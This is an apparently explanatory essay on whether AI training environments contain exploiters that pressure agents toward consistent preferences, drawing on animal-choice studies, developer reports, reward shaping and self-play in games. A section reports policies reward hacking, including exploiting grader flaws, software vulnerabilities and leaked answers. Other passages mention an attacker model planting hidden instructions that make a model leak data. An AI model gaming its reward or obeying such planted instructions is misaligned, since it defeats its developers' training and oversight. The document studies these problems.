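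*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an AI Impacts summary page written primarily by Grace, lists the conditions under which pressure toward consistent preferences would lead an agent to change itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic loss large enough to make fixing it a priority, respond to that loss by becoming more consistent, and be able to alter its own preferences. The page allows that this pressure may be so weak that it often doesn't matter.

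Reinforcement learning makes some of this easier because the algorithm changes the network from outside, so the agent needn't notice or care about its own inconsistency. The loss must still be realistic and large enough. Robert's prices usually cause such a loss because he spends money every year, but a cyclic preference among three things that an agent rarely trades may not.

### Bales on benefits and costs

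Bales argues that the drawbacks of making an AI's preferences fully consistent would probably outweigh the benefits. He thinks the benefits are small because hypothetical exploitation does no harm and chance exposes only some of the flaws in an AI's preferences.

Even against a real adversary, consistent preferences give an agent limited protection. Fraudsters use false information, and nations use military threats. Both methods work on victims whose preferences satisfy every axiom, so an adversary who can't find a money pump can try another method.

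Consistency has drawbacks besides diverting effort from other abilities. Choosing exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would is computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed model of the world. The agent can use a coarser model or an approximation, but it then loses detail or accuracy. Bales also suggests that more intelligent agents may find it harder to be consistent, since they draw finer distinctions and so have more preferences that can conflict. Many animals roughly satisfy axioms that people violate, although he does not treat this as decisive.

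Cyclic preferences can also cause losses when an AI system designs its successor. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will give up resources to get A instead of C, which is a worse outcome by the original system's preferences. This is a reason to doubt that AI systems would correct their own cyclic preferences, but it matters little for reinforcement learning, where the reward determines what counts as an improvement, rather than the current policy's preferences.

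Bales adds democracies to his example of company boards that vote by majority. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Competition could still remove other kinds of inconsistency. If a board paid twice as much for the same saving in one factory as in another, the waste would reduce the company's profits every year, whereas a voting cycle may cost nothing until somebody puts the motions to the board in an order that loses the company money.

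Robert saves fewer lives than he could with his actual budget, so Bales's point about hypothetical exploitation doesn't apply to him. Bales's point about trade-offs still applies, because comparing every possible purchase takes time that a hospital could use for something else.

Bales accepts the weaker claim that development will push advanced AI towards approximating agents that can't be exploited, especially in situations it is likely to meet, and that this push will be stronger where exploitation is a serious risk. The tool-call example supports the part about likely situations and suggests that the push could be strong for trade-offs that affect reward in most episodes.

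### When maximising reward produces cyclic choices

So far, inconsistency has always reduced reward, even if only slightly. But some research on animals and people suggests that maximising reward can produce choices that look cyclic.

*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows that an animal can violate transitivity by following the strategy that maximises its fitness. An option the animal doesn't choose now may still be available later as insurance against a run of bad luck, so having that option changes which risks are worth taking.

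An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An animal needs 3 units of food over two days to survive. Each day it visits one of the same two feeding patches.

- Patch A yields 3 units with probability 0.2, 1 unit with probability 0.6, and otherwise nothing.
- Patch B yields 2 units with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing.
- Patch C yields 3 units with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing.

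If the animal makes the best possible choice on the second day, its first choice gives it these chances of survival:

| Patches available | Chance of survival by first visit | Best first visit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 72%, B: 68% | A |
| B and C | B: 70%, C: 51% | B |
| C and A | C: 51%, A: 44% | C |

The animal picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and each choice maximises its chance of survival. For instance, visiting A first is a good choice when B is the alternative because, if A yields only 1 unit, B will probably supply the 2 units the animal still needs. When C is the alternative, the animal usually starves if A yields only 1 unit.

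A trader would have trouble exploiting this apparent cycle. If the trader sells exclusive access to one patch for both days, the animal has a 64% chance of survival with B, 51% with C and 36% with A, so it ranks B over C over A, without a cycle. The apparent cycle comes from describing the options too coarsely. The animal was choosing between "A today, with A and B available tomorrow" and "B today, with A and B available tomorrow".

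McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, from the same research group, later reached a similar conclusion about time. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* finds that maximising gain can lead to violations of transitivity. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* illustrates this with a property developer who renovates one house at a time. House B may be better than house A when those are the only two options, but because renovations take different amounts of time, a third house on the market can make A the best purchase. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* stresses that an option's value also depends on the chooser's state.

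Some cycles remain under a fuller description. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) showed 28 people two streams of bars side by side, with nine pairs per trial at 0.4 seconds a pair. Participants had to choose the stream with the greater average height, and accurate choices earned them more money. In some trials, the researchers used streams A, B and C, which had equal averages but were arranged so that A was taller than B in six of the nine pairs, B taller than C in six, and C taller than A in six. Participants chose the stream that was taller more often 61%, 63% and 62% of the time in the three comparisons.

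Tsetsos and colleagues explain this with a rule they call selective integration, in which people give less weight to the lower bar in each pair. Suppose three job candidates score (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) on three criteria. Each totals 6. If a judge compares two candidates at a time and halves the lower score on each criterion, the first candidate beats the second by 5.5 to 4.5, the second beats the third by the same margin, and so does the third against the first.

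The rule discards information, but it can improve accuracy when the brain makes random errors in adding up the evidence, known as late noise. Discounting the lower bar usually widens the gap between the running totals, which makes these errors less likely to reverse the choice. In simulations, equal weighting was best without late noise, but some discounting was better when late noise was present, and the best amount increased with the noise. Across four experiments with 93 people in total, participants with more estimated late noise discounted more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. The rule also made people less accurate when the stream with the higher average won fewer pairs.

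It is less certain whether these people have cyclic preferences. In a fourth experiment, 21 participants made the same three comparisons repeatedly. Eleven of them significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who usually chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C at least half the time. But a person whose ranking changes from trial to trial can violate this condition even if every ranking is consistent, just as majority votes can form a cycle when every voter's ranking is consistent. For any mixture of consistent rankings, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at most 2. The averages in the first experiment add up to 1.86, so consistent rankings alone could produce them. Only three of the 21 participants in the fourth experiment failed a test based on this limit, although Tsetsos and colleagues consider the test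 too conservative for their task.

Redescribing the options could remove the cycle in both the foraging and the bar experiments, but only the foraging redescription adds something that affects reward, because the patches available tomorrow change the animal's chance of survival. The bar redescription adds the number of pairs in which a stream has the taller bar, while the task rewards only average height. The bar choices are therefore inconsistent by the standard of the task, even if the rule behind them earns more money overall.

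Reward can't correct the cycle directly, because both choices are equally good in the equal-average trials. Training on accuracy could even strengthen the rule that produces the cycle. But this depends on noise that the decision-maker can't remove, and a digital network may have much less of that noise than a brain.

### What an indifferent environment corrects

An environment without an exploiter still penalises an agent for trading off things that affect the reward at inconsistent rates, as long as the agent often has to make those trades. It puts little pressure on inconsistencies among things that the reward counts equally, or that the agent rarely encounters together.

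Studies of roundworms show a similar mixture. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms' choices were consistent with maximising utility, on a test that accounts for quantity as well as quality. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a full cycle of preferences among three odours. The researchers adjusted the doses until they found a combination that reliably produced the cycle. Worms constantly have to choose food, but they may never meet that combination of odours outside a laboratory. Neither study measured how natural selection acted on these choices.

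*Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston et al., 2007) makes the general point that several rules may do well in the environment where they evolved, but some of them may do very badly in a new one. A trained policy may have the same problem if training tests only some of the trade-offs it could face. Suppose an agent learns to manage processor time, memory and network credits. Its training tasks often make it trade processor time for memory, and memory for credits, but never processor time for credits. The reward teaches it that a minute of processor time is worth 2 gigabytes of memory, and that a gigabyte is worth 2 credits. To be consistent, it should value a minute at 4 credits.

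The network will get this third rate right without training on it if it has learned a common scale of value for all three resources, but if it has learned two separate habits, the third rate could be anything. Suppose it is one credit per minute. A trader who offers slightly better than the agent's own rates can give it one credit for a minute, half a gigabyte for the credit, and a quarter of a minute for the half gigabyte. The agent has then lost about three-quarters of its processor time, even though it learned both exchange rates tested in training.

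## Whether common training environments contain an exploiter

The trader who took the agent's processor time used the one exchange rate that training had never tested. Training could have corrected that rate if a similar trader had been part of the environment. Four questions help to establish whether an environment contains one:

- Does another party respond to what the policy does?
- Does that party choose its offers in view of the policy's weaknesses?
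- Does it gain from the policy's losses?
- Do those losses lower the policy's reward?

A party is an exploiter if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. The fourth question matters because training corrects only what lowers the reward.

### What developers train on

There is no public census of training environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, describe a market that remains "largely behind closed doors". One interviewee called code and mathematics the most plentiful kinds of environment. Others expected rapid growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

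Some developers do publish counts. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, report training a language model on 147 environments that contain 2,201,439 tasks.

| Sector | Environments | Share of environments | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 48 | 32.7% | 4.2% |
| Science and education | 22 | 15.0% | 84.7% |
| Financial services | 21 | 14.3% | 0.5% |
| Life sciences and healthcare | 16 | 10.9% | 0.9% |
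| Information and media | 15 | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| Recreation and games | 13 | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| Professional services | 8 | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Industry and infrastructure | 4 | 2.7% | under 0.1% |

The training system picks an environment and then a task within it, so the share of environments is a better guide to what the model practised than the share of tasks. Finance and games, where a rival is most likely to appear, make up 34 of the 147 environments, or 23%. But the games include NetHack, a single-player dungeon game, and much financial work involves no trading.

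Other developers count different things. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 coding tasks and 4,417 general tasks, the last group set in 1,827 synthetic environments. *ToolVerse* (2026) offers 422 environments for tool use. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on one of Nvidia's open models, names 15 targets for its main stage of reinforcement learning, from terminal use and search to mathematics and chat. Neither trading nor negotiation is among them. These counts can't be added together, because a coding environment often holds a single task while a simulated office application may hold hundreds.

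The table below gives the usual answers to the four questions, though individual environments can differ.

| Environment | Does another party respond? | Does it target weaknesses? | Does it gain from losses? | Do losses lower the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | No | No | No | Only if a check fails |
| Tool and computer use | Usually only software | No | No | If the grader looks for them |
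| Simulated customers | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | If they change the final records |
| Reward models | Only with a score | No | No | If the reward model detects them |
| Forecasting | No | No | No | Yes |
| Trading on past prices | No | No | No | Yes |
| Negotiation | Yes | Sometimes | Often | Yes |
| Text games against copies | Yes | Yes, as the copies learn | Yes, in zero-sum games | Yes |

### Tasks with an automatic check

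In a mathematics task, a program or another model compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. In a coding task, the grader usually runs a set of tests. No other party makes the policy an offer in either task, so no one can exploit a cyclic preference.

Tool and computer use gives the policy more ways to waste resources. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of the Airbnb website. It fails the task if it picks a more expensive listing. But the listings and prices don't change in response to its earlier choices, so nothing steers it towards a bad deal.

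Whether waste counts depends on the grader. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes an unusually strict rule for tool use. The reward is normally the share *c* of required criteria that the model meets, less a term for prohibited content. If the model causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes

R = 0.25*c* − 0.25.

A model that meets every criterion but also makes one unrequested purchase earns 0 instead of 1, so a pointless trade would lose it the whole reward. However, the environment has no one to propose such a trade.

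Developers do consider the policy's weaknesses when they choose tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Zarov and colleagues automate a similar choice by returning more often to tasks on which the model's attempts earn widely different rewards. If the pool contained a losing trade that the policy sometimes accepted and sometimes refused, this system would probably offer it more often. But it couldn't create trades outside the pool, and it would give low priority to a losing trade that the policy always accepted, because every attempt would earn the same reward.

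*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model closer to an exploiter, which is trained to construct tasks and rewarded for making them difficult and correct. If difficulty means that other models fail, the task-maker gains from their failures. But it looks for problems with checkable solutions, and there is no correct preference among three equally graded options. It would expose a preference cycle only if it built a task in which the cycle made a policy waste something the grader counted.

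The same developers turn failures that employees report into training environments that reproduce the user's pattern of behaviour. Real exploiters can therefore influence training indirectly. If a user talked the model into a series of bad trades and an employee reported it, the next model could practise against the same series. However, the simulated user wouldn't search for a new trick when that one stopped working.

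### Simulated customers

A simulated customer does respond to the policy. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent serves the customer through the company's order or booking system. The customer has scripted objectives (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). The agent succeeds if its replies contain the required information and the final database matches the single correct outcome. Developers also train on such tasks. *MIMESIS* (2026), which uses learned user simulators as training environments, includes τ-bench and a persuasion task among its training tasks.

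The customer and the agent usually want the same thing. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) notes that standard simulated users tend to be too cooperative, a flaw it calls "benevolence bias". In *T1-Bench* (2026), another test, the designers steer the customer towards completing the task efficiently, so the customer has no reason to lead the agent into a loss.

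Researchers have built less cooperative simulated customers, who may be manipulative or malicious. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites a simulated customer's instructions and favours versions that lower the agent's score on τ-bench. For this search, the answer to the second question is yes, and so is the answer to the third if a lower score for the agent counts as a gain for the search. But the researchers use it to evaluate agents, not to train them. They also require the customer to keep progressing towards its original goal, which would probably rule out a customer who asks for three exchanges that lead back to the original item.

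Even with such a customer, a check on the final database could miss the loss. Suppose the customer persuades the agent to exchange A for C, C for B and B for A. The order is then the same as at the start, so the agent fails the check only if the database also records the fees.

Safety training often includes an opponent. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, an attacker model rewrote instructions hidden in documents until a smaller model followed them, but the attacks were meant to cause a forbidden action, such as leaking data, rather than a losing trade.

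### Reward models built from human ratings

When no program can check a reply, developers often train a reward model on human ratings and use its scores as the reward. The reward model only grades the policy's replies. It makes no offers and gains nothing when the policy does badly.

Some reward models compare two replies, and in theory their preferences could be cyclic. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia's developers stopped comparing the policy's replies with one another and instead compared each with a fixed reply from another model. Each reply then gets a score against the same reply, and scores cannot form a cycle. The paper doesn't present this as a way to prevent cycles. The change concerns the consistency of the reward and doesn't test whether the policy would accept losing trades.

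*Nemotron 3 Ultra* also describes looking for weaknesses after each round of this training and collecting new data to address them. Like other ways of selecting tasks, this puts pressure on faults that the developers notice. If a user loses money because of the model's advice, the loss doesn't affect the reward unless the reward model can detect it in the reply.

### Forecasts and markets

Forecasting resembles betting, and some of its training questions come from betting sites. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a model on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. At several dates before each event is settled, the model searches the news and states a probability for each outcome, without betting against anyone. Its reward is based on the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, where lower is better.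 Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 questions from news articles and rewarded a combination of accuracy and a version of the Brier score. This training also made the model's forecasts more consistent.

The Brier score penalises inconsistent probabilities without an exploiter, but the penalty is small when the inconsistency is small. Take the agent from the Dutch book example, which gives a statement and its denial 0.51 each. Exactly one of them is true, so its squared errors always add up to

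0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002.

If a model gives a probability of 0.51 to both an event and its negation, its squared errors add up to 0.5002. If it gave each a probability of 0.5, they would add up to 0.5. The inconsistency therefore worsens the score by only 0.0002 points, whereas a bookmaker could use it to make 2 cents on each pair of $1 bets. More generally, if both probabilities exceed 0.5 by *e*, the score worsens by 2*e*² points and the bookmaker gains 2*e* dollars on each pair. Points and dollars are different units, but the penalty shrinks faster than the bookmaker's profit as *e* gets smaller. The bookmaker can also increase the profit by raising the stakes.

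The scoring rule penalizes this inconsistency only if training includes questions about both the statement and its denial. *ALPHABET* avoids the problem within each question by requiring one set of probabilities covering all the outcomes. The model could still give inconsistent answers to two related questions. This would lower its score, but no one would be choosing pairs of questions to find such cases.

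Trading environments make losses count more directly. The finance environments that Zarov and colleagues describe include backtesting, in which a strategy trades on past market data. Past prices don't change in response to the policy, so the market can't adapt to exploit it, though a regular pattern in the data could still expose a preference cycle by chance. In environments where the goal is to build wealth, their algorithm puts heavy weight on large losses, so training would strongly correct a policy that traded itself close to ruin.

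This training could work against learning to refuse because, in several environments with both positive and negative rewards, Zarov and colleagues leave attempts that earn zero reward out of the update to discourage inaction. They don't link this rule to money pumps. But if a trading environment contained one, an attempt that refused every offer would earn zero and so receive no reinforcement. The algorithm could still make some accepted trades less likely by comparing attempts that lost different amounts.

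### Negotiation and games against copies

A training environment can contain other agents without containing an exploiter. Zarov and colleagues trained groups of up to nine copies of their model, which sent one another messages and divided up the work. About 90% of the training tokens came from these groups. Every member of a group received the same reward, so none could gain from another's losses.

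Negotiation and competitive games, by contrast, can contain an exploiter. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) surveys more than 2,000 papers on reinforcement learning environments. Its table of representative multi-agent environments has eight entries under game theory, social interaction and negotiation for language models, all from 2024 or later. One group of entries comes from TextArena, a collection of text games that includes Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances, and the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. TextArena also includes the stag hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating, so a partner gains nothing from the policy's mistakes.

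Another entry, SPIRAL, trains a language model by having it play games against itself. One of the games is Kuhn poker, a two-player version of poker with three cards and one round of betting. If the model folds too often when its opponent bets, the opposing copy earns more by betting with weak cards, so training makes such bets more common. Each chip one copy wins comes from the other and lowers the loser's reward. The answer to all four questions is therefore yes.

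Even so, a model playing Kuhn poker never has to choose among three items that it might rank in a circle. A negotiation game could come closer to a money pump if it gave each player a value for every good and allowed repeated exchanges. A player who paid to swap goods in a circle would then lose points, and an opponent who noticed could repeat the trades. Training could remove the pattern only if an opponent first discovered it.

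Luo and colleagues' table lists games that researchers have built, but not how often developers of leading models train on them. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned growing interest in training on multi-turn conversations between a user and an agent. Such training would create more opportunities for an exploiter, but only if developers gave the simulated user something to gain from exploiting the agent.

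### When the policy exploits the designer

Exploitation is common in these environments, but the policy is often the one doing the exploiting. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as a problem in which models converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. The policy adapts its behaviour to weaknesses in the designer's grading and gains reward, while the designer pays for training without getting the intended result.

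Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. During a single training run, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, and others stopped the model from finding answers without solving the problem. One public set of coding tasks, for example, left the correct repair in the project's version history. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents often attempted reward hacking or crashed their environments by accident, and that some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that more capable policies were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy.

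How often this happens depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize reward hacking from one coding problem to another.

The closest parallel to a money pump arises in reward shaping, where designers add small rewards for progress. Suppose a robot starts 10 steps from its goal and has 100 steps to get there. The designer gives it 1 point for each step towards the goal, nothing for a step away, and a bonus on arrival, which ends the episode. A robot that walks straight there earns 10 points plus the bonus. A robot that spends the first 90 steps going forward and back before walking to the goal earns 55 points plus the same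 bonus, so it does better however large the bonus is.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 how to avoid this. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they mention a simulated bicycle whose designers had rewarded it for moving towards a destination without penalising it for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start. Their solution is to give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and to make the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ equal to

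F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward one step later has relative to the same reward now. When these extra rewards are discounted and added up over an episode of T steps, all the terms in the middle cancel:

Σₜ γᵗF(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

If every episode ends in a state with zero potential, the extra reward totals −Φ(*s*₀) whatever the policy does along the way, so it can't change which policy is best. The same holds for endless episodes if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

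For the robot, the designer can set γ to 1 and the potential to minus the distance from the goal. The robot then gains 1 point for each step toward the goal and loses 1 for each step away, so going round in a circle earns nothing. Every route that reaches the goal earns 10 points before the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any extra reward that depends on states and actions but does not have this form, there is some environment in which the policies that are best with the extra reward are not best without it. Some such rewards cause no trouble in a given environment, because the policy can't return to an earlier state or because going in a circle earns too little to be worth the time. But if a circle earns extra reward and the policy loses no other reward by following it, a policy that maximises reward will repeat the circle as often as it can.

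The same cancellation applies to the agent with cyclic preferences. If each item had a fixed utility *u*, the gains from its three swaps would add up to zero:

[*u*(C) − *u*(A)] + [*u*(B) − *u*(C)] + [*u*(A) − *u*(B)] = 0.

So no utility function can justify the 3 coins it pays per circuit. The robot's designer likewise awards 1 point each time the robot steps forward and then back, although this brings it no closer to the goal. In effect, the policy is pumping the designer, and the training algorithm reinforces that behavior.

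Some rewards in current environments already avoid such loops. Zarov and colleagues mention changes in portfolio value as a source of intermediate reward in finance. Because Zarov and colleagues don't discount rewards, these changes add up to the final value minus the starting value, so a circle of trades earns only what it made or lost. In software tasks, they suggest measuring progress by the proportion of tests the current program passes. A careless version that gave the model a reward each time a failing test passed, but deducted nothing when the test failed again, would reward the model for repeatedly breaking and repairing the same function.

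Designers fix such exploits, much as a trained policy learns to avoid losses to an opponent. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments every one to three days, looking for suspicious scores and checking how the best attempts had earned theirs. When they found a loophole, they changed the environment. These repairs make the reward harder to exploit, but they don't expose the policy to anyone who would exploit its preferences.

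## Training against a fixed opponent and training by self-play

Researchers have mostly used two-player games to study what an exploiter adds to training. They can train one policy against a fixed opponent and another against an opponent that learns, then work out how much a good enough player would win from each policy.

### Exploitability and best responses

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Let J(π₁, π₂) be player 1's average return when player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂, so that player 2's average return is −J. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define the exploitability of the two policies as

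expl(π₁, π₂) = ½ · [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)],

where the maximum is over all policies π₁′ for player 1 and the minimum over all policies π₂′ for player 2. A policy that reaches the maximum or the minimum is a best response. The formula gives the average winnings of a perfect opponent that plays half its games in each seat.

Averaging over the seats matters because many games favour one seat. In a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, perfect play earns the first player about 0.55 points a game. This advantage appears in both terms of the formula and cancels, so perfect play has an exploitability of zero in any such game. Two policies with zero exploitability form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own policy.

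Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and an opponent plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A player who always chooses paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, so earns 0.1 a game on average. Always playing rock earns 0 and always playing scissors earns −0.1, so paper is the best response. Yet a player who always chooses paper loses every game to one who always chooses scissors, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. Choosing each move at random a third of the time earns 0 on average against any opponent, so nobody can exploit it.

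Reinforcement learning against the 40/30/30 opponent would therefore make an agent more exploitable if it started with the even mix. Paper has an advantage of 0.1 and scissors has an advantage of −0.1, so the updates make the agent play paper more often and scissors less often. During training, its reward rises from 0 to 0.1 a game while its exploitability rises from 0 to 1. The training data doesn't show the rise in exploitability, because the opponent never starts playing scissors more often.

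Training against a fixed opponent can also remove an agent's weaknesses. A poker player who folds the best possible hand loses money against almost anyone, so training against most fixed opponents would discourage the habit. But such training corrects only the weaknesses that the particular opponent punishes, and it rewards the agent for relying on that opponent's faults.

### Trading profit for safety

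An agent can also choose a strategy between the even mix and always playing paper. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, studied this compromise in two-player Texas hold'em. They solved a modified game in which the opponent follows its expected strategy with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. With p = 1 the solution is the best response to the expected strategy, and with p = 0 it is an equilibrium policy. For values of p in between, the agent gives up some profit to limit its worst-case loss. The resulting strategies were much more robust than best responses and still profited from the opponent's suspected tendency.

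The arithmetic of rock-paper-scissors shows why the compromise can be a good bargain.

| Policy | Earnings against 40/30/30 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Each move one-third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

The policy in the middle row keeps two-thirds of the profit with a third of the exploitability. It solves the modified game when p is between about 0.83 and 0.95. For lower values of p, the even mix is best, so an agent with a one-in-five chance of meeting an exploiter should not try to profit from this opponent. Ordinary training against a fixed opponent corresponds to p = 1, which makes no allowance for an exploiter.

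The trade-off is this harsh partly because the agent plays the same way against everyone. An agent that remembers earlier rounds can play safely until an opponent shows a weakness. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) built such an agent for three-card Kuhn poker and six-card Leduc hold'em. Its network reads a record of all the previous hands against the current opponent. It trained against a league of its strongest earlier versions, a wider sample of its earlier versions, and a set of hand-coded flawed players, such as one that nearly always raises and another that nearly always folds.

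In Leduc, the agent won 1.10 big blinds a hand (a big blind is the standard unit of betting) against the flawed players it had trained with, and 1.16 against new ones. With the record of earlier hands hidden, the same network won only 0.54 and 0.52, so about half of its profit came from adapting to the opponent. In Kuhn poker, where a single hand reveals very little, hiding the record cut its winnings against familiar players from 0.38 to 0.09.

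The agent also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium policy in Leduc, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that it doesn't sacrifice basic strength to make its profits. This is weak evidence about exploitability, because a player who always chooses paper in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even against an opponent who picks moves uniformly at random. An exploiter might play badly for fifty hands to draw the agent into a risky style and then punish that style. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test the agent against opponents that adapt.

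### How self-play produces an exploiter

In self-play, the opponent is the learner itself or one of its earlier versions. This opponent is trained on its own reward, which it can increase by exploiting any weakness in the policy, so it needs no separate objective for finding weaknesses.

Suppose the policy now plays rock 30% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 30%. Always playing scissors against it scores an average of 0.1 per game. Single-game results vary by about 0.8, so by the earlier rule of thumb, detecting this advantage takes roughly 70 games. Training then makes the copy play scissors more often, and playing too much paper starts to lose. If the opponent were instead a fixed player using the even mix, playing too much paper would not lower the policy's average score, so training would not correct it.

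An exploiter also penalises small faults more heavily than an indifferent environment does. For the model that divided its tool calls unevenly, halving the fault cut the loss to a quarter. In rock-paper-scissors, reducing the policy's excess of paper over rock from 10 percentage points to 5 only halves the exploiter's profit.

The pressure still depends on whether the copy can find the winning reply. In rock-paper-scissors, it has only three moves to try. In a longer game, exploiting a weakness may take a precise series of moves that the copy has never made, in which case self-play is no more likely to remove the weakness than training against a fixed opponent.

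### Why self-play can go round in circles

Finding a weakness doesn't mean that the next update brings the policy closer to equilibrium. Against the policy that plays 30% rock, 40% paper and 30% scissors, scissors earns 0.1, rock loses 0.1 and paper breaks even. The update therefore makes scissors more common and rock rarer, and hardly changes how often the policy plays paper. Soon there is too much scissors, rock becomes profitable, and the policy starts to overuse rock. (The agent always prefers winning to losing, so this cycle of strategies is not a cycle of preferences.)

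Matching pennies shows the process in its simplest form. Two players each show a coin. Player 1 wins a point if the coins match, and player 2 wins one if they differ. Let x be the probability that player 1 shows heads minus the probability that it shows tails, and let y be the same difference for player 2. Player 1's average return is then xy, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players follow the gradient of their own return with step size η, each update changes the policies as follows:

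x → x + ηy,  y → y − ηx.

Each update multiplies x² + y², the squared distance from equilibrium, by 1 + η². With a step size η of 0.1, the players end up about 64% further from equilibrium after 100 updates. Each update improves a player's result against the opponent it has just faced, but the players spiral away from equilibrium until the probabilities reach their limits.

Rudolph and colleagues describe the general problem similarly. Policy-gradient methods can learn random policies, but in naive self-play they tend to cycle, diverge or behave chaotically. Some other methods estimate the value of each action and choose the best, so they can't represent a random policy. In rock-paper-scissors, any policy these methods can learn will lose every time to some opponent.

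### Regret and the average policy

A learner that cycles through policies may still have a good average policy. Suppose two players both choose rock in the first game, paper in the second and scissors in the third, and then start again. Each of their policies is maximally exploitable when they use it, but a player who picked one of the three at random before each game would be playing the even mix.

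A standard theorem makes this precise with the idea of regret. A learner's average regret is how much more it would have earned per game if it had used the best single policy from the start. Suppose two learners play T games, changing their policies as they go, and each ends with an average regret of at most e. Let J̄ be player 1's actual average return, and let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be the average policies, which pick one of a player's T policies at random before each game and keep to it. The two regrets give

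max J(π₁′, π̄₂) − J̄ ≤ e,

J̄ − min J(π̄₁, π₂′) ≤ e.

Adding the two lines removes J̄:

max J(π₁′, π̄₂) − min J(π̄₁, π₂′) ≤ 2e.

Neither player could therefore gain more than 2e by switching from its average policy, so the average policies are within 2e of equilibrium. Their exploitability is at most e, because the formula above divides by two.

The theorem gives no guarantee about the last policy, which is usually the one a developer wants to keep. In the rock, paper, scissors sequence, both players tie every game. After every third game their regret is zero, because no single policy would have earned them more, but the last policy they used has an exploitability of 1. The theorem also requires the learners to have low regret, not just to play each other, and naive gradient training with a constant step size doesn't guarantee low regret.

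### Three ways to control the cycling

Fictitious play trains each new policy as a best response to the average of the earlier ones. If a learner once played too much paper in rock-paper-scissors, that bias stays in the average until other policies dilute it, so the next policy is still trained against it. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the average goes to zero. The method takes a lot of compute because finding each best response is a full reinforcement learning problem. Double oracle, a related method, trains each new policy against an equilibrium mixture of the earlier policies instead of their plain average.

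Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, reduces regret directly. It tracks regret separately for each situation that a player can distinguish, such as holding a queen after the opponent has bet. It weights these regrets so that low regret in every situation guarantees low regret in the whole game, and by the theorem the average policy then approaches equilibrium. It usually converges faster than fictitious play, but it is harder to combine with neural networks because the most direct way of doing so gives the network very noisy feedback.

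Regularisation makes the latest policy settle down, so there is no need to reconstruct an average. In matching pennies, add a pull of strength α towards the even mix:

x → x + η(y − αx),  y → y − η(x + αy).

Each update now multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − ηα)² + η². With η and α both equal to 0.1, the players end up about 39% closer to equilibrium after 100 updates, instead of 64% further away.

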